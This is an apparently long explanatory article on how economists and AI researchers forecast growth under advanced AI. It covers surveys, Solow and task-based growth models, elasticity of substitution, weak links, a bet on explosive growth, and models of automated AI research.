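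The respondents also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026. They might now think the rapid scenario is more likely, and there is some evidence that views had already begun to shift. In February 2026, a separate panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on this survey, gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. This could happen if people disagree mostly about the economy, but also if they start from past growth rates and don't move far from them.

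### Is 3.5 percent too low?

Karger and colleagues think some respondents may have done that, because the survey displayed past data prominently next to each question. Growth of 3.5 percent looks low for a world in which AI has surpassed people at most tasks for two decades, partly because economists expect fewer people to be working. They forecast that labour productivity in that world will grow 4 percent a year, about twice the current rate.

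The task-accounting formula gives another check. With rapid progress, the economists expect TFP growth of 2 percent a year by 2030 and 2.5 percent by 2050, compared with about 1 percent now. The difference adds up to roughly 30 percent more TFP over 25 years. They also expect generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050. Taking that as the share of work AI affects, and using a labour share of 60 percent, AI would have to cut the cost of that work by somewhat more than half:

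0.6 × 0.62 × 0.83 ≈ 0.31

(The 0.83 is a log gain, equal to a 56 percent fall in cost. The 62 percent leaves out work that AI does with nobody present, so the true figure could be lower.)

So the forecast isn't absurd as arithmetic, but it seems doubtful that people would still do more than a third of their work without AI twenty years after it could do most tasks better and no more expensively. The economists can point to the slow spread of electricity. Bayesian Investor replies that existing firms don't need to adapt if AI can start and run new ones that compete with them. If that is right, how fast AI spreads depends on what it can do, and the two can't be cleanly separated in forecasts more than about ten years ahead. The rapid scenario also includes AI systems that finish years of research in days, which the formula leaves out.

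### Asking for inputs instead

In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues took a different approach, surveying 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how often people would use AI for what it can do, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone or with a person, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. Rather than ask respondents to forecast growth, they put each person's answers into their scenario model.

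The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030 and people to use it for 40 percent of what it could do. The median estimate was that AI cuts the time a suitable task takes by about a third. Among the 3,259 people who answered all five questions for 2030, the model's median result was 5.3 percent growth that year, close to the middle of the three 2026 scenarios. The public in the survey by Karger and colleagues had directly forecast 2.4 percent.

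Much of that gap arises because the 2.4 percent is a five-year average, whereas the 5.3 percent is for the last year only, when growth in the model is fastest. In the model, GDP is 8.6 percent above its path without AI by 2030, which implies average growth of about 3.6 percent over the five years. The two surveys also had different respondents and were conducted several months apart.

The rest may depend on how Korinek and colleagues turned tasks into an affected share. They count each of the eight tasks as an equal slice of cognitive work, leave 5 percent for work that people must do in person, and multiply by the 62 percent of employment that is cognitive:

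6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44

But they also asked employed people what share of their working time goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer in cognitive occupations was 27 percent, while the task list implies 71 percent. Using 27 percent would lower the affected share from 0.44 to about 0.17. If the effect on GDP shrank in proportion, average growth would be around 2.7 percent, close to the public's direct forecast. People may be underestimating how exposed their own jobs are, or the eight eye-catching tasks on the list may not represent office work well.

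When a survey asks for inputs, respondents don't need to know what normal GDP growth is, so past growth rates can't anchor their answers. But respondents also don't choose most of the economic assumptions. Korinek and colleagues set the supply of capital, the stickiness of wages and the number of new tasks to the same values for everyone. The middle half of respondents ended up with growth between 3 and 10 percent, and all of that spread comes from their views on AI, its use and the job search, so a survey like this can't show whether people disagree about the rest of the economy.

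### What to work on together

If Cunningham is right, economists and AI researchers should start with capabilities. At a 2025 conference on AI, Cunningham heard repeated calls for more theory, better measures of what AI can do, and models that explain its progress from underlying causes. Economists could then let the share affected by AI grow over time instead of treating it as fixed.

Karger and colleagues' results suggest working on the economic response instead: how long adoption takes, how much new work appears, and what governments do when people lose jobs. AI researchers could still help judge which of the delays that held back electricity would also hold back a system that can redesign a firm's procedures itself.

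The survey of adults suggests asking the same people to forecast both what AI will be able to do and how the economy will change. Such a survey should describe AI in 2040 as well as in 2030, and express what AI can do as a share of paid work. Someone who expects AI to be able to do most paid work cheaply by 2040, but still forecasts growth of 2.5 percent, could then say which step between AI's abilities and growth they doubt.

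## What do standard growth models predict when machines can replace workers?

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5 percent a year if AI surpasses people at most tasks. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent from a simulation in which AI does all human work. Textbook growth models can produce either figure, because growth in them stays slow as long as production needs people and can become very fast once production no longer needs them.

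### Growth when machines need workers

Most of these models descend from the Solow model, in which people save part of each year's output and invest it in new machines and buildings while some of the old ones wear out:

growth of capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

Suppose each worker produces $100,000 a year with $350,000 of capital and earns $60,000. Output is then 28.6 cents a year per dollar of capital. If people save 25 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by 0.25 × 0.286 − 0.05, or about 2 percent a year.

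If people start saving 35 percent of their income, capital growth jumps to 5 percent and then slows. The number of workers hasn't changed, so as machines are added, there is less of a worker's time for each one. With a capital share of 40 percent, doubling the machines raises output by only about a third. Output per dollar of capital falls until it reaches about 20 cents, when capital growth is back at 2 percent. Incomes end up about a quarter higher than they would have been, but grow no faster than before.

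Lasting growth in the Solow model has to come from technology that has the same effect as adding workers, say 2 percent more each year. Output and capital then also grow by 2 percent a year and the labour share stays constant, a pattern economists call balanced growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, notes that much of modern growth theory is built on two regularities, that output per person grows at a steady rate and that the labour share hardly changes. The first has held up well in the United States, where income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1880, through the arrival of electricity, engines and computers (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

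Balanced growth follows from the model's assumptions, so it is not evidence that AI will leave growth steady. The capital share, the second regularity, is already less constant. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the capital share of American private business at 33 percent in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth sped up with the Industrial Revolution, so steady growth is fairly recent. In Jones's gloomier reading of the same record, the great inventions kept growth from slowing down, and AI is just the next one.

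### When machines can do everything

Now suppose capital can do every task. Twice as many machines can then make twice as much, because they no longer have to share a fixed number of workers. Economists call this the AK model, since output is a constant A times the stock of capital K. As Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains, adding capital no longer brings diminishing returns. The Solow equation still holds, but output per unit of capital doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so the growth rate lasts:

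growth of output = saving rate × A − depreciation rate

If A, the yearly output in dollars of a dollar's worth of machines, is 0.286, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, as before, but now without technical progress. If A is 1.0, it grows by 20 percent a year. Full automation is therefore compatible with slow growth, and the growth rate depends on A.

That depends in turn on the cost of a machine worker, meaning a machine that can do whatever an average person does at work. In the example economy, capital earns $40,000 on each $350,000, or 11.4 percent. A wage of $60,000 equals the return on $525,000 of capital, so firms will start buying machine workers once they cost less than that. But a $525,000 machine worker also needs the usual $350,000 of equipment, and the two together produce $100,000 a year, or 11.4 cents per dollar of capital. A quarter of that isn't enough to replace the 5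 cents of capital that wears out each year. Such machines are worth buying to work alongside people, but an economy with only machine workers would shrink.

A formula in Trammell and Korinek's survey makes it possible to work out how much cheaper the machines would have to be. These are approximate figures for the example economy, with a saving rate of 25 percent:

| Cost of a machine worker | Output per dollar of capital | Long-run growth a year |
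|---|---|---|
| $525,000 | $0.11 | −2% |
| $207,000 | $0.20 | 0% |
| $114,000 | $0.29 | 2% |
| $33,000 | $0.60 | 10% |
| $14,000 | $1.00 | 20% |
| $8,000 | $1.40 | 30% |

The price at which automation starts to pay is 37 times the price at which it brings 20 percent growth. Where a machine worker will fall in that range is mainly an engineering question that depends on the price of robots and chips, the power they use, how many hours a day they run and how long they last. A robot that works around the clock could replace about four people, so it could cost four times the price in the table and have the same effect. If it wears out in five years instead of twenty, the 20 percent growth in the fifth row drops to about 11 percent, because the faster wear affects only the machine workers, which make up about 60 percent of the capital. Economists know little about these quantities, and AI researchers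 and roboticists rarely express what they know as the cost of replacing one average worker.

Growth also depends on the saving rate. If people saved 50 percent of income, A would need to be only 0.7 for growth of 30 percent. Trammell and Korinek say the saving rate could rise or fall. Higher returns might encourage people to save more or let them save less, and income would shift from wage earners to owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income.

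The speed of automation has little effect on the long-run growth rate in this model. *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) reports that output in Korinek and Suh's simulations grows about 19 percent a year, doubling every four years, if full automation takes five years, compared with 18 percent a year if it takes twenty. Faster automation makes this growth start sooner, but saving, depreciation and the productivity of capital still determine the rate.

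Growth can also be fast without full automation. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can do all the work of making more machines, but consumer goods and services still need people. The stock of machines can then grow by 20 percent a year. If capital's share of consumer production is 40 percent and workers are neither very easy nor very hard to replace (an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of exactly one), consumption grows by 0.4 × 20, or 8 percent a year.

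If technology (A) also improves, growth keeps accelerating. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second. The fixed supply of land and minerals would slow this down. With 5 percent of income going to such resources, the survey's formula gives 20 percent growth in output for every 1 percent of technical progress, compared with about 1.5 percent while labour is also fixed. Growth would eventually stop if other inputs could not substitute for resources at all. Trammell and Korinek think that limit is far away, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. But we can't infer from this how fast a country can build power stations and grid connections.

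### When half the work becomes free

Machines may take over some tasks long before they can do all of them. Suppose people do all the work in an economy and machines then start doing half of the tasks at no cost. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, tasks combine like the stages of a journey. A driver who could cover the first half of the distance instantly would double her average speed for the whole trip, but no further improvement on that half could help her. Output likewise doubles if the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers, and output doubles again, to four times its original level.

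Both results come from formulas in Jones and Tonetti's paper, in which s is the share of tasks that become free and σ is the elasticity:

workers stay put: output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

workers move: output is multiplied by (1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

The second formula assumes that people are equally good at all tasks. For s equal to one half, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay put | Workers move |
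|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is near zero, production needs inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so a free input can't make up for a shortage of another. All of the gain then comes from moving workers. When the elasticity is one, the economy can make up for any shortage by using enough of what is free, so output has no upper limit. Much of the range of forecasts could therefore come from this elasticity, which economists know only roughly, and from an easily overlooked assumption about whether workers move.

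Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI did all cognitive work for free. If this work accounts for a third of GDP and the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, as they assume, GDP rises by less than a fifth. If AI did only software work, which makes up 2 percent of GDP, the gain would be under 1 percent. Both calculations assume that displaced workers stay idle. If the office workers moved into the other jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double. GDP would then rise by almost half, assuming no change in the capital that earns the remaining third of GDP.

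All of these are one-off increases in the level of output, so the growth rate depends on how long they take. A fourfold increase spread over ten years is growth of 15 percent a year, while over thirty years it is less than 5 percent. After the transition, growth is limited by the remaining weak links, the tasks that still need people. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, and people get better at those tasks by half a percent a year, growth eventually slows to half a percent a year, however rich the economy has become. Economists call this drag from slowly improving work the Baumol effect.

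### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how strong the drag has been. In their task-based model, both machines and people can get better at each task. This gives a version of the TFP equation:

TFP growth = human improvement + other sources + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Nobody observes these rates of improvement directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer them. In American private business between 1950 and 2023, output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in the labour share, rose by 2.3 percent a year. Automation contributed to this growth by letting workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which, with an elasticity of 0.3, adds 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. That leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at the tasks they kept. This is plausible,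 as Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950. Since TFP nevertheless grew by 1.2 percent a year, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

In this model, replacing a person with a machine does not itself raise TFP, because firms switch when the two cost the same. TFP rises afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti find that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had improved at the same rate but never spread beyond the tasks they already did in 1950, because the improving machines would have been working on a shrinking share of the economy.

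The weakest input is the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. Its estimates for private business were 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". If automation actually happened half as fast, the machines' lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the finding for private business disappears. The result has also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. In the March version of the paper, which gives the 87 percent figure, they warn on the first page that the numbers may change.

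The low elasticity has better support. Economists who estimate how easily capital replaces labour mostly get values between 0.3 and 0.7. In this model the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those estimates also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. The history of computers is more intuitive evidence. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that spending on it shrank relative to everything else, like the paint in the house-painting example.

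### Slow and fast projections

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent in 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether a few tasks will always require people.

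In the second projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income becomes infinite before 2060, which in practice means the model is no longer usable. The projection starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so it shows how a computer-like economy would grow rather than a path from today's economy. A later version includes a faster scenario called "Moore's Law everywhere", after the long-running increase in the number of transistors on a chip. Growth in that scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

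Jones expects something between the extremes. He expects AI to have modest effects on growth for at least a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In the longer run, growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's article. The translation includes a disclosure that Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after finishing the article.

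### Does AI fit the historical pattern?

The historical projection assumes that AI will spread from task to task much as earlier machines did. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey praises the model as an account of past growth. But he doubts it will persuade anyone who expects AI to be different, because nothing in the model is specific to AI. Coey was responding to an earlier version of the slow projection, in which output is 4 percent above trend by 2040, and he suggested five changes.

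One possible change to the model is to let researchers choose what to work on. In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks at once, whereas real firms would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was holding them back. This is a fair criticism, but firms have always had that incentive, so the historical rate of automation already reflects their response to it. The objection would be stronger if AI made research much easier to redirect, or if so few weak links remained that a large part of the world's research could go into each.

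Another option is to add digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment in AI. This alone may make little difference, because the model already treats a machine that does a task as capital and allows capital to fully replace people within a task. The model lacks a machine that can learn many tasks at once. In the model, machines take over tasks one after another at a pace based on past experience, whereas a general-purpose digital worker could take over a large block of them in a few years.

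Coey also suggests that the model let people and machines do a task together. If AI helps a nurse or an electrician work faster without replacing them, it improves the weak links, which would speed up growth. The other two suggestions concern research. AI might make science more productive than it was in the decades from which Jones and Tonetti took their parameters, and AI that improves AI may need to be modeled separately. Coey doesn't build the extended model, so the essay shows where the projections could be too low, but not by how much.

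Bayesian Investor, the forecaster from the survey by Karger and colleagues, thinks that nearly all of his disagreement with the model is about when capable robots will arrive. He expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and he argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these the economy needs for growth. He forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

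His main evidence is that AI can complete ever longer tasks, and that other tests of cognitive work show a similar pattern. This is evidence of a break with the past in office work, which Jones and Tonetti's estimates would miss because their data end between 2017 and 2023. It is weaker evidence about wiring and nursing. He believes that software is no longer the main obstacle for robots and that the remaining work is fairly ordinary hardware engineering. Even if he is right, the robots would also have to be cheap for growth to be fast. A robot that matches an electrician but costs $200,000 per person replaced would lead to automation without fast growth, at least in the example economy.

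People could also keep many jobs without slowing the economy. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper by Pascual Restrepo in which firms may never automate a large part of present-day work, because growth may not depend on it. In his model, some human tasks remain because replacing them isn't worthwhile. Jones and Tonetti instead treat every task as essential, so any remaining human task must limit output. Predicting how far the jobs that AI can't do would limit growth therefore requires knowing how much the economy depends on them, as well as how many there are.

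Potlogea and Ho (2025), researchers at Epoch AI, call Baumol effects "overrated" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In their model, which includes investment in computing, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and it reaches 30 percent a year when AI has automated 50 to 70 percent. Growth usually still accelerates greatly in the model when the tasks that haven't been automated limit output more strongly.

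The apparent conflict with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about how quickly automation happens. Potlogea and Ho's default setting implies an elasticity of about 0.6. With that value, the formula for workers who move shows that free automation of 30 percent of tasks multiplies output by 2.5. Growth averages 20 percent a year if that happens within five years, and 3 percent if it takes thirty. Using Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 would reduce the five-year figure to about 11 percent, which is still several times the usual growth rate. Weak links limit the gain from each round of automation, but they can't keep growth low if the rounds come fast enough.

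Jones and Tonetti base their speed on history, while Potlogea and Ho base theirs on assumptions about how computing power turns into automation. Neither basis is obviously right. Potlogea and Ho concede that their default prediction of 23 percent growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely, and that their model leaves out robotics and the time firms take to adopt new technology. They also mention an effect that would make growth faster. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that an AI workforce can grow much faster than a human one, and that the economy may have increasing returns to scale, so that doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output. Potlogea and Ho write that the growth of AI labour could be enough for explosive growth even without increasing returns.

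### A bet against 15 percent

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), accept most of this theory. They show that a slightly extended Solow model can produce explosive growth from innocuous-looking numbers, and they expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly. But they consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline, though they offer it as a rough guide, not a forecast.

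In Moll and Imas's account, double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of shifting their money to goods that still need human contact, messy work or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
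5. Technology itself advances explosively because AI automates research.

The first two correspond to the speed of automation and the elasticity of substitution, which largely determine the results of the models above. The third concerns who has the income to spend. The Solow model leaves this out because everything people save in it automatically becomes investment.

Weak links make the fourth assumption more important. Jones notes that they delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, since disrupting one task can stop the production that depends on it. Suppose a sector such as payments does 5 percent of the economy's tasks, and attackers cut its output by 90 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and resources can't be moved in time, total output falls by about 31 percent. An economist who relies on a low elasticity to predict slow growth should therefore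 also expect such attacks to cause large losses of output.

The fifth assumption is stronger than the theory requires. In the AK model, growth of 20 percent needs no advance in technology once machine workers cost about $14,000, and Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Explosive research might be the only way to make machine workers that cheap by the 2030s, but then it is one possible route to fast growth, not an additional condition. Requiring four assumptions instead of five raises the chance that they all hold. If each had an independent 60 percent chance, all five would hold 8 percent of the time and four would hold 13 percent of the time. The assumptions are probably not independent, since AI that can automate research well would presumably also automate other work faster.

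Moll and Imas also advise people to think about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7 percent a year, while one that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Moll and Imas expect most people to give lower forecasts this way. The exercise is a useful check on casual talk of double-digit growth. But people's sense of how rich a country can plausibly become is also based on the last century, so the exercise may anchor them on past growth as firmly as the survey by Karger and colleagues did.

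In August 2026 Moll bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count, and the population figure includes only human beings, even if official statistics ever count AI systems. The three staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho.

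At those odds the bet is fair if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and the other side thinks it is higher, perhaps much higher, since $100,000 would matter less in a world that was growing explosively. The bet would settle only part of the disagreement, because Moll and Ho would win even if growth reached 12 percent in 2032, far above the baseline of 4 to 5 percent, or took off later, in 2036.

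### What standard models leave out

The largest omission from these models is delay. In the Solow model, a new machine is productive as soon as someone pays for it, and in Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task as soon as capital becomes cheaper than labour. Neither model includes the slow reorganisation that delayed the gains from electricity, or regulators who forbid a machine to do a job it could do well. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of past automation implicitly includes such delays, because it measures what firms did, but it can't show whether AI will shorten them.

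The models also treat all capital as interchangeable. A unit of capital takes one unit of output to produce, whether it goes into robots, data centres or office buildings, and in the simplest versions it all wears out at the same rate. The models can represent falling computing prices only as a general improvement in machines, and they omit shortages of chips or electricity unless the modeller adds them. Simple versions also take technical progress as given, although AI might change its pace.

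New products are missing for a different reason. In a model where every task is essential, adding a task can reduce output because it adds another possible weak link. Jones and Tonetti avoid this by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, a tractor steered by satellite is a new way to till the soil. A treatment for a previously untreatable disease is harder to describe this way. Moll and Imas add that, in any case, GDP may not include all of the benefit from AI.

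Economists developed these models to explain countries where growth stayed close to 2 percent. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, one participant warns that a simplification that was harmless in that setting may not be harmless outside it. The other replies that double-digit growth has happened many times in poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Those countries show that an economy can build factories, roads and power stations that quickly. But they could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere, whereas the first economy to run on machine workers would have to develop them as it grew.

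## How much does growth speed up if AI automates research?

Most of the models above take technical progress as given. To find out whether AI could speed it up, economists add an equation for how research produces ideas. Anton Korinek co-wrote two 2026 papers that do this, and their results look contradictory. In one, faster research adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030. In the other, automating software research makes growth infinite within six years.

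### An equation for ideas

In a semi-endogenous growth model, research adds to a stock of ideas, A:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of ideas = ν × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

R is research input, including researchers, equipment and computing. The constant ν (nu) fits the equation to observed growth. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how discoveries increase with research input. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the discoveries. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is below 1, growth gets harder to sustain as ideas accumulate.

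Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and 1 − φ to 2.86, a value they derive from a study of declining research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, a stock of ideas that is 10 percent larger needs 31 percent more research to keep growing at the same rate. Without AI, the stock of ideas in the model grows 1.67 percent a year, which requires research input to rise 4.8 percent a year. GDP growth accounts for 2 percentage points of that increase, and a rising share of GDP spent on research accounts for the rest.

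A λ of 1 may be too high for AI. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that many AI researchers working at once may achieve less than the same effort spread over time. They might also crowd into the same topics. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may adopt AI sooner, so this is weak evidence about λ.

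### When growth feeds on itself

If research input rises by 1 percent and stays there, the stock of ideas grows faster for a while, then slows down and ends up λ / (1 − φ) percent above its old path. This ratio is the return to research, and with the values above it is 1 / 2.86, or about 0.35.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation gives:

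growth of ideas = constant × A^(λ − (1 − φ))

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than 1 − φ, so that the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), is above one. With λ at 1 and a return of 2, each doubling of ideas takes 29 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings happen within 3.4 years. With λ still at 1 and a return of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

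No real process reaches infinity. One reason, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is that a new generation of AI always takes some time to build. The paper therefore describes growth that climbs to a very fast but steady rate and later stops when ideas reach a ceiling.

The feedback is stronger when capital can accumulate. Suppose that ideas raise TFP and that people spend fixed shares of output on investment and research. One percent more ideas raises output by 1 percent immediately. Some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again, and the total rise is eventually 1 / (1 − capital share) percent. With a capital share of 40 percent, that is 1.67 percent. Research input rises by the same amount, so growth accelerates without limit if:

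return to research + capital share > 1

The return of 0.35 applies to ideas that make labour more productive. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so the return in TFP terms is 0.6 × 0.35, or 0.21. The capital share would therefore have to exceed 79 percent, but it reaches only 55 percent in the most extreme of the 2026 scenarios.

If machines can do all the work, the capital share is 100 percent and any positive return to research is enough for explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for standard research-based models. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone would speed up a transformation of the economy but might not be enough to cause one.

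### Why the effect is tiny by 2030

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, which is 0.28 in logarithms. Research receives the same share of GDP in both cases, so research input is also 0.28 higher. Multiplying by the return to research gives the eventual effect:

0.35 × 0.28 ≈ 0.10

The stock of ideas ends up about 10 percent above its old path, but this takes decades. A third more research raises the growth of ideas only from 1.67 to about 2.2 percent a year, and most of the extra research arrives after 2027. With these parameters, the stock takes more than 14 years to get halfway to its new path. By 2030 it is 0.6 percent above the old path, which adds less than 0.4 percent to TFP, compared with 13.4 percent from cheaper tasks.

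The effect is tiny mainly because research input rises by only a third, and only partly because of diminishing returns. If AI instead multiplied research input by ten at the start of 2028, the same equation would put the stock of ideas more than a fifth above its old path two years later. In this model, AI helps research only as much as it helps the average industry, and physical tasks remain weak links. That assumption may be reasonable for drug trials, but software research has far fewer physical tasks.

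The model also leaves out any effect of new ideas on AI itself. Korinek and colleagues choose how fast AI improves in each scenario, so the affected share and the gain per task already include any contribution from AI that improves AI. Someone who expects automated AI research to bring better systems sooner would need to raise those inputs, and the result would appear in the 13.4 percent, not in the 0.6. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the innovation effect "likely a lower bound".

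### How the other model produces an explosion

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide research into sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. They call growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, so it would eventually pass the usual threshold of 30 percent a year. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, explosive growth requires that a dollar spent on running AI ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

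The loops can accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a model in which the strengths of the loops add up. Suppose better software improves software research with a strength of 0.7, and AI revenue spent on chips and data adds another 0.4. Either loop would fade by itself because its strength is below one, but together they total 1.1, so growth accelerates.

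In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and automation in the other sectors is only 5 percent. Growth becomes infinite within six years. These are the main differences from the scenario model:

| Assumption | Korinek and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | One stock for the whole economy | Several sectors that help each other |
| AI's role in research | Raises GDP, which pays for research | Replaces researchers |
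| Effect of ideas on AI | None; AI progress is an input | Better software speeds up research |
| Outcome studied | The economy in 2030 | Whether growth keeps accelerating |

Another difference is that ideas in the scenario model improve workers but not machines. Korinek and colleagues say this hardly matters by 2030 but would matter more later. As the economy automates, fewer tasks benefit from ideas of this kind, and the model omits the feedback through capital derived above.

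The two results are compatible, because the explosion depends on AI having taken over all software research, and none of the 2026 scenarios assume that. The results differ most in how much AI adds to research input and whether the resulting ideas improve AI. Weak links matter less to the disagreement. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, and fast-spreading automation is also why Potlogea and Ho get fast growth.

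Opinions vary on which loops are strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance at about 50 percent for the software loop, 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology, and 80 percent for one in which it increases chip production. These figures are judgements. The software loop could start soonest because it needs no new factories, but it is also the least certain because it depends entirely on the returns to software research.

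### What the laboratories know

Economists have long records of patents, crops and computer chips, but little data on research inside AI companies. They lack an estimate of the return to research in software, which could be far above the 0.35 for the whole economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the progress of AI software with growth in the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster, which implies a return above one.

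The laboratories were also adding computers during those years. If some of the progress came from running more experiments, comparing progress with headcount alone exaggerates what extra researchers achieve. Cunningham and colleagues count both researchers and computing for experiments. They estimate that each of these inputs roughly tripled every year, as did software efficiency, so the return to research is about one.

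They then work out how useful AI would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. Tripling effective compute adds about 7 points. Tripling software efficiency has taken three times the research effort, so those 7 points would have to triple research effort by themselves, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

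Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At 15 percent per point, research at Anthropic would have become about 12 times as productive between the two. Engineers there reported a fourfold gain in a survey, or 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is probably too high. They conclude that AI progress did not yet sustain its own acceleration over this period. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average over 16 points could understate the gain from the latest point.

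The conclusion also depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that the efficiency of training methods as a whole rises tenfold a year. Using it would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent per point, below the reported 9. A laboratory could narrow this range by publishing how much computing it used to train its recent models.

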